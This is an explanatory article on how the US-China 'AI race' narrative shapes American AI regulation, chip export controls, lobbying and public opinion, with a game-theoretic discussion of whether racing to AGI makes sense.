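# How the US-China AI Race Narrative Affects Regulation, Investment and Frontier Development

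## What people mean by an AI race with China

The term "AI race" commonly describes the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. Officials under Presidents Trump and Biden, technology executives and research institute analysts have used this description to justify measures as different as more public money for AI, limits on chip sales to Chinese buyers and fewer rules for US AI companies. Scholars call the description the race narrative, which distinguishes it from the competition itself.

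The race narrative raises three questions that people often treat as one: whether it is true, whether those who repeat it believe it, and whether it changes what they do. The answers can differ. A government may act on a false narrative, and a politician may sincerely believe a true one but still have other reasons for a decision.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the best-known American ones. Their main Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data, and each later use of it takes more calculations. Compute is the computing power used for both. It comes from specialized chips, many of them from the American company Nvidia, in data centers that can hold hundreds of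 thousands of them.

Several of these companies say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) point out that it might not be obvious when AI reaches that point. Superintelligence usually means an AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field.

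An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its responses. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the top American ones are not, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. No government can recall parameters once they have been released. Advanced chips are easier to restrict because they are physical goods that few companies can make. Export controls are government limits on selling or supplying chips, equipment or models abroad.

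### From China's 2017 plan to the slowdown debate

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the narrative, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017. The main events since then are these:

- **2017:** China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.
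- **2021:** The US National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for Chinese competition.
- **October 2022:** The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to leading American ones and set off new calls for deregulation in Washington.
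- **July 2025:** The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.
- **Autumn 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Trump refused with the words "Whoever wins AI, wins", which Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

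### Three different prizes

People who talk about an AI race with China seldom say what the winner would get. At a July 2025 event called "Winning the AI Race", Trump said that America was going to win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported that promoters of the idea had several things in mind at once: research breakthroughs, control of technical standards, and being first to AGI or superintelligence. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races, one of them a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. Most of the policy disputes are about three prizes.

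One prize in the race is AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes why some people expect the first country to build it to dominate all others. They expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on how good a country's existing systems are, so the leader would improve faster than its rivals and even a small lead would grow. The leader would use its better AI to develop new weapons and defenses, until it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give a country lasting dominance over all rivals. On this view, reaching AGI a few months late could be as bad as never reaching it. The argument also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. Amadori and colleagues note that a rival school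 accepts much of the same forecast but expects humans to lose control of the AI.

In the military version of the race, each country tries to make better use of AI in its armed forces and intelligence services than the other does, for example in processing intelligence, speeding up decisions and running autonomous systems. This does not require AGI, and getting a model into service matters more than inventing it first. Kahl and Mitre think the United States is more vulnerable in this race than in the sprint for AGI, because its security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the latest models, while the Chinese state requires civilian industry to share technology with the military. The military race also has no obvious finish line, because an advantage lasts only until the other side catches up.

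The third version is a contest for market share, in which each country tries to get the world to use its chips, cloud services, models and standards, which people in the industry call the tech stack. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the second Trump administration's AI policy, as saying, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes this sort of "platform race" as a game without an end, decided by how widely each platform is adopted. Some who favor this version regard AGI as a distraction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent a "distraction".

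The difference affects policy on chip sales to China. Someone who fears that China will reach AGI first would want Washington to block a large sale of advanced Nvidia chips to a Chinese AI company, because each chip would add to China's compute and shorten the American lead. Anthropic has argued for tight controls on these grounds, and Transformer traces the Biden administration's strategy partly to the same concern. Someone who cares about adoption would support the sale, because it would keep a Chinese developer dependent on American hardware and take business from a Chinese chipmaker. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own chips, and Nvidia has said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

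Officials who see the race as military ask whether the chips, or what the buyer does with them, can reach the Chinese armed forces. Washington justified its chip controls largely by citing Chinese military capabilities and cyber operations, as He and Heeks (2025) recount in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*. But where the state deliberately joins civilian and military research, a seller can rarely be sure that they won't, and a cautious official will tend to refuse the sale.

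People can hold more than one version of the race at a time. Kahl and Mitre recommend strict export controls to protect the lead in research, and also public financing to spread American infrastructure in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The two policies are compatible when they apply to different countries, but they conflict over China, which is both the rival to hold back and a large market. Brookings reports that Washington later relaxed its controls on one Nvidia chip, the H200, and that Beijing responded with import limits to protect domestic chipmakers. Those limits fit a government that also wants its own tech stack, and make little sense if its overriding aim is to reach AGI first.

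### Framing and securitization

Framing an issue means choosing which of its features an audience should focus on, and that choice makes some remedies look natural and others odd. In the debate of autumn 2026, for example, Amodei presented a slowdown as a way to give safety work time to catch up. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump called the proposal a conspiracy that would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. Both reactions turned a question about the technology's safety into one about which country would gain.

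Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the race narrative in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, before most of the events above. They acknowledged that it had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of the narrative. Competitors in a race may cut corners on safety and governance, and they may come into conflict. Talk of a race can help bring about those dangers even where the race is not yet real, so Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to frame AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this point to China, arguing that a country that is not racing at present may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold.

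Securitization is a stronger form of framing. A speaker securitizes an issue by presenting it as a matter of national survival, with an external threat so grave that exceptional measures become acceptable. Ordinary objections, such as the cost of a measure or its effect on civil liberties, then carry less weight. Drawing on 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, He and Heeks use the concept to sort the vocabulary of the debate. They treat "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" as securitizing terms, with "cold war" adding military imagery and a historical parallel, while "AI competition" and "AI race" can be used without securitizing the issue.

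Saying that someone has securitized AI does not imply that the threat is imaginary. The literature that He and Heeks reviewed gives serious reasons for treating AI as a security matter: most AI techniques have both civilian and military uses, they are harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and governments are investing in military applications. Critics answer that American officials have overestimated rivals before, as with the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap," neither of which existed, and that technology companies and defense contractors profit from the alarm. Zeng, one of the scholars in the review, argues that China's central government also securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, companies and the public, even though Beijing officially rejects talk of a new cold war.

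### What would show that the narrative changes decisions

Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a Senate hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the remark as evidence that the arms-race narrative is a central argument for limiting regulation in the United States. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the argument changed any decision. A politician who already dislikes regulation will use whatever justification works best, and Trump, by Garekar's account, also favors light rules because he thinks AI is supercharging the economy. The argument changed a decision only if the decision would have been different had nobody been able to invoke a race with China. Nobody can observe that directly, but some kinds of evidence bear on it.

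Timing can rule out causes. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said that R1 proved the president right. R1 may have been a good argument for the revocation, but given the timing it can hardly have been the reason for it. The wider race narrative was more than seven years old by then, so it remains a possible cause. The order of events can also lend some support to a causal claim. The National Security Commission on AI recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and the controls followed in 2022. They came a month before the release of ChatGPT, so public excitement over chatbots cannot explain them.

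People who share the race narrative often recommend different policies. Biden's and Trump's officials both spoke of beating China but drew opposite conclusions about chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause in AI development, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he proposed legal speed limits for American developers. Trump started from a similar fear and wanted no slowdown at all. The narrative may still rule out some options, such as a full stop by one country.

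The race narrative is weaker in Europe, but Hsiao reported that European governments also said in September 2026 that halting AI was not an option. This suggests that a government can refuse a halt without being one of the two supposed racers. Europe is an imperfect comparison, however, because EU policy has adopted some of the logic of a global AI race, as He and Heeks note.

Private statements are often better evidence of belief than speeches. Transformer cites two examples. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that their conversations with senior Biden officials, who spoke on condition of anonymity, always came back to China. That suggests conviction, although the officials knew they were talking to journalists. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public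 money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Internal memos in which officials weigh the options would be stronger evidence than either example.

Experiments come closest to isolating a message's effect because they assign messages at random. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy. Each email contained a story, expert information or only a description of the organization, and framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers measured engagement by clicks on further material and by sign-ups and attendance for a webinar. Compared with the description alone, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent.

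The competition frame got no more attention from legislators than the ethical one. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of stories that got legislators' attention, one about growing rivalry between the United States and China and the other about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The experiment's emails went out in late 2021, before the chip controls and ChatGPT, so the result may not hold for today's audience. The experiment also measured only attention, so a legislator who opens a fact sheet about China may still vote as before.

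## Who promotes the race narrative and how the public receives it

American companies have warned legislators about Chinese competition since at least 2018. The most detailed account of these warnings is a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, which Liu used as the basis for much of Transformer's history of the narrative. The four argue that technology companies used the threat of China to promote measures as different as export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

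He and Heeks give companies a smaller role in promoting the narrative. Their literature review found that the "AI cold war" framing comes largely from state actors and policy commentators, who regard AI as key to national security and ideological competition. The influence of these groups is hard to separate from that of companies, because the companies, agencies and think tanks involved share people and money.

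### Facebook and the antitrust argument

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified in the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Asked about excessive regulation, he said that companies should obtain special consent for features such as face recognition, but that Americans still had to be able to innovate "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* reports both parts of his answer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes the answer as a warning against consent requirements, although Zuckerberg had endorsed them in it.

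Zuckerberg also told Senator Dan Sullivan that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat", according to *Senator Sullivan 5 Questions to Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, a transcript from the senator's office. A press photographer photographed the notes Zuckerberg brought to the hearing, and Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* quotes the prepared answer to a question about splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

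Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same case on television in May 2019, a week after the company's co-founder Chris Hughes called for a break-up. She said people worried about the power of American technology companies but also about Chinese ones, and "those companies are not going to be broken up". Agence France-Presse (2019) reported that she also thought a break-up would not address people's underlying concerns.

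Both executives argued for leaving large American companies intact, and neither argument depended on AI. Lobbyists soon restated the case in terms of national security. In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the security dangers of several antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials followed with a similarly worded letter. According to the AI Now Institute, *Politico* later found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce extended the argument to a federal privacy bill, this time citing a global race with China in AI.

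### What OpenAI asked for

In 2017, Altman reportedly asked intelligence officials for public money. By March 2025, OpenAI was asking for more. In a 15-page response to the White House's call for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) warned of a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "determined to overtake us by 2030". It grouped its proposals under five headings and used China to argue for all of them.

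| Subject | What OpenAI wanted | The argument from China |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Relief from state rules on frontier models for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones |
| Exports | Easier sales to most countries, with strict controls on China kept in place | China will press other countries to adopt systems such as DeepSeek's |
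| Copyright | Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the works anyway |
| Infrastructure | Tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees and faster permits | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the CCP backs |
| Government use | Faster approval and purchase of AI tools by federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces |

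OpenAI makes its strongest claim in the copyright section, where it writes that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use all the data they like and American companies lose their fair use rights. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, which is accurate if the count includes "PRC" and "CCP", the abbreviations OpenAI mostly used.

Few of the proposals would have burdened OpenAI much. One would have required AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power, and OpenAI defended it without mentioning China. OpenAI wanted allied countries to ban Huawei's chips, but it was noncommittal about export limits on trained models, which could have affected its own products, and wrote of "controls on model weights—if any".

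### Contractors, officials and funders

Defense companies began promoting the race narrative even earlier. In 2017 the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest over AI to the space race. Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI models, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest wins. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War". Palantir and Scale AI have both held large Pentagon contracts.

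Politicians of both parties use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Biden's farewell address, in which he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

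Officials don't accept every use of the argument, however. In a July 2021 executive order on competition, Biden rejected the reasoning in Zuckerberg's notes. The order called for answering powerful foreign monopolies with more competition at home rather than tolerating domestic ones.

People move between government and the organizations that advise it. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, closed in October 2021. That month its chair, Eric Schmidt, and another of its leaders, Ylli Bajraktari, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded group with much the same aims. Several people behind the 2022 chip controls had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and in the White House science office. Three of Trump's senior technology advisers have ties to technology investors or companies.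 Sacks has invested in Palantir and xAI, Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI.

Transformer also traces the funding of the Biden-era network. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded CSET, the research organization RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the journalism center where Liu works. Readers therefore have reason to check the article's treatment of the foundation against other accounts, although Liu does name organizations it funded among those that appear to have shaped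 Biden's policy.

Such links show who had access to officials. They are weaker evidence of who persuaded whom, because an administration that already worries about China will hire people who share the worry.

### Campaigns and super PACs

Since 2024 the argument has also appeared in campaigns aimed at voters. When California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

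Super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, came next. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favor a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta has set up two super PACs, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere.

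By spring 2026 the campaigners were also using China to explain domestic opposition. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how industry allies attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scholars. It also notes a theory that Chinese propaganda was behind some of the resistance to data centers. *WIRED* had reported that a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to present China as a technological threat.

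### The Senate's AI hearings

Little published research examines how the narrative enters lawmaking. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a shared understanding of AI, and grouped these passages into themes. Industry representatives were the largest group, at ten of sixteen participants by Leach's count, though that total does not match the 21 witnesses.

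Three themes came up repeatedly: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what Leach calls AI nationalism. AI nationalism is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. It is broader than the race narrative, because a witness can express it without mentioning a contest, for example by calling light regulation the American way. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told senators that the United States had historically let markets lead, and cautioned them against adopting China's state-driven rules. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, wanted senators to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to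 promote AI that strengthens open societies.

Leach concludes that industry first linked unfettered development to American values and that senators then took up the link, but the quotations don't establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Senators also had other sources on China, including the 2021 report from Schmidt's commission. Leach illustrates the themes without counting how often each came up or comparing these hearings with others. The analysis shows that companies and senators shared a vocabulary, but either side could have learned it from the other, or both from somewhere else.

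### Self-interest and sincere belief

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, argued that many prominent promoters of the race stand to benefit from it directly, through investments, looser rules or influence. Liu concedes that some of them sincerely believe the narrative. Most of their actions fit either motive, since an executive who fears China and one who merely wants a subsidy would both ask for the subsidy. Cases where the two motives would lead to different positions are more informative.

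Companies' positions on chip exports often seem to match their commercial interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Anthropic does not sell chips, so export controls do little harm to its business, and they hold back its Chinese rivals. Nvidia, which loses sales to the controls, calls them misguided. But Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, thought the most advanced chips should remain under export controls, even though AMD sells them. She also saw an opportunity to get American AI technology out into the world. The government was then planning to let AMD and Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

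For the most part, each company's view of the race suits what it sells. Self-interest can spread the narrative even if company leaders are sincere, because investors and boards tend to back executives whose convictions are good for business, and companies publicize the convictions that help them.

Amodei's later proposal for legal speed limits on American developers is better evidence of conviction, since Anthropic would have to obey them. But limits that bind every competitor would set a leading company back less than slowing down alone would. A writer at NonZero Newsletter considers Amodei's hawkishness more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's, but notes that both companies invoke China in their lobbying.

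In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness," an essay warning that the survival of the free world was at stake and calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. Shortly afterward, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, which Transformer says manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. These investments suggest that Aschenbrenner expects the build-out to succeed, but they are weaker evidence of a Chinese threat, because the fund can profit from the build-out whether or not China is racing.

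People who warn about China have sometimes taken a different tone at other times or with other audiences. Two years before warning the Senate about Chinese companies, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in an attempt to charm the Chinese government. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, alleged in Senate testimony that the company's leaders had misled Congress about their dealings with Beijing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. If the allegation is true, Meta's warnings about China were at best selective.

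Altman's motives are harder to determine. Fortune reported that in September 2026 he said Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI development. The 2025 submission had suggested no such deal. Altman may have changed his position because the technology became more alarming, or because talk of a slowdown had become popular. OpenAI's internal discussions from those months could show which, as could its willingness to support a deal on terms that would hurt the company.

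### What Americans tell pollsters

A large majority of Americans want their country to lead in AI. In spring 2025, RAND asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or higher. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or higher.

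RAND took these answers as strong public support for the administration's aim of winning the race, but respondents did not have to rank AI leadership against other goals or say what they would give up for it. The answers also suggest that wanting America to lead and worrying about Chinese leadership are separate attitudes. People who knew AI applications better cared more about American leadership, after RAND controlled for age, sex and education, but they were hardly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the wish to lead has more to do with the technology's promise, and the worry about China with general views of China. That worry has limits in practice, as DeepSeek's app topped the American download charts in January 2025.

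Poll answers change when keeping the lead in AI means giving something up. In April 2026, the pollster Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most chose stricter rules, even if that could mean ceding the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it. The company had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development.

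A third poll, covered in Semafor's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), is weaker evidence. AI safeguards and copyright protection had more support than the statement that it is important for America to lead China in technology. However, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned the survey. Greater support for one statement than for another also doesn't show which people would choose if they could have only one.

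An older experiment helps explain why the same people can want both. In the late 2010s, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told all their American respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead and quoted a national security official. The other two warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all. Everyone then responded to two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up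 some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement on military investment and the one on cooperation. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a correlation of −0.05 between the two sets of answers, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation. The nationalist article barely changed opinions. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were also more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives.

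This experiment provides limited evidence about the race narrative itself. Every respondent had already read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment cannot show how people answer when nobody mentions one, and the nationalist article may have added little to what they had just read. The Hawking article warned of the same war as the Musk article but changed little, which suggests that the Musk article's effect depended on its wording or speaker. The result still fits the later polls. People seem to approve of leadership, cooperation and safety rules one at a time, and to think about trade-offs mainly when someone points them out.

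Voters can consistently want both an American lead in AI and strict rules. A voter may want America to lead because she expects its AI to be safer, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards would be worth less to her. She may also doubt that strict rules would make America lose its lead. Change Research asked voters to accept that they might, but a possible loss to China is easier to accept in a poll than an actual one. The polls also don't define "stricter rules". Someone who wants companies to test their models before release might still object to a law that keeps the best models off the market.

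## Whether AI competition has the features of a race

Whether the United States should race China to AGI depends partly on whether there is anything to win at the end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a country as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals'. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they first set out the case for it as four premises:

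1. Developers can build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to AGI too, or probably will.

The second premise, that AGI would give its holder lasting dominance, makes the contest a race because a country that comes second may never get another chance. Without lasting dominance, the loser could catch up later, as it can in economic growth, which people don't usually call a race.

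Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much depends on this premise with a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to race. The numbers rank the outcomes for one country, and only their order matters.

| Outcome for one country | The racers' view | Adding the dangers of a race | Also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
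| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racers' view, a country should race whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Adding the dangers makes the result worse but doesn't change either country's best move. If the decisive advantage is in doubt, however, a country gains by racing only if its rival races.

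Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only if "dominant" means better whatever the rival does. In the last column of their table, racing is never the worse choice, so a worried government might still race as a precaution. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. They also mention that human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival. A government that agreed, and thought a race likely enough to cause extinction, might hold back even if its rival raced.

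### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for the second premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night and completing decades of military research in a few years. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead is worth. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition suffered 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq.

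Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He thought nuclear weapons would not save the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

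The Gulf War shows what a lead of decades can do to a conventional army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The claim that a two-year lead could become a twenty-year lead also depends entirely on the forecast about automated research.

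Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI development safer. In his view, a lead of only two months would force the United States to rush through the most dangerous period, while with two years it could give up part of that lead, for example by delaying for six months to make sure it could control its systems. Once it was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting limits on the technology. He called the hope for a safety treaty before then "fanciful", because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

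In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed a milder approach, an "entente strategy", which he described as his current guess. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits with any country that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than continuing to compete. The lead could be temporary at first, but Amodei hoped that democracies could make it last and bring about an "eternal 1991".

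By January 2026 Amodei sounded more worried. *The Adolescence of Technology* compares a fight between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. Amodei was "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold, and thought the stakes were too high to rely on it. He also named democratic governments and AI companies, including by implication his own, among those who might misuse powerful AI.

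In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, but he kept the rest of the 2024 entente strategy, in which democracies were supposed to scale quickly. His essay urged the US government to keep the best AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of Chinese hands, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If democracies are now to slow down and stay ahead, more of their lead has to come from holding China back.

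Events have partly borne out Aschenbrenner's essay. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts that had specific dates and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to treat AI as a security matter above all, but Washington loosened some export controls and companies made commercial deals that did not fit that expectation.

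### Whether there is a finish line

Trump's AI Action Plan compares AI competition to the space race, which ended when an astronaut stood on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that military AI has no such endpoint, because each side keeps adding capabilities and the other keeps copying them. In their view, a leader could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They write that anyone who means this by "winning" should tell the public.

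This objection is strongest against politicians who promise victory without describing it. Aschenbrenner described victory as a lead so large that China would have to accept American terms, so his argument depends on how large that lead must be. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics.

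Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that there may be no single threshold. If AI systems improved through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. It would then matter little who reached any given level first, and much more whether anyone could get far enough ahead, for long enough, to build the weapons.

### How quickly a lead leaks away

Arbel and Tokson think this is unlikely, because a company that pushes ahead often ends up helping its competitors. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, is harder to detect and stop. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot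 AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering and so used more compute on each answer. Researchers had long suspected that this would give models new abilities, but competitors could not be sure it would work at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so other companies could put people and money into it with much less risk of wasting them. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

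Arbel and Tokson add that o1 changed what the companies were competing on. Much of the American lead had rested on chips, data and money. With reasoning models, clever algorithms mattered more, and Chinese developers could innovate there, not just follow.

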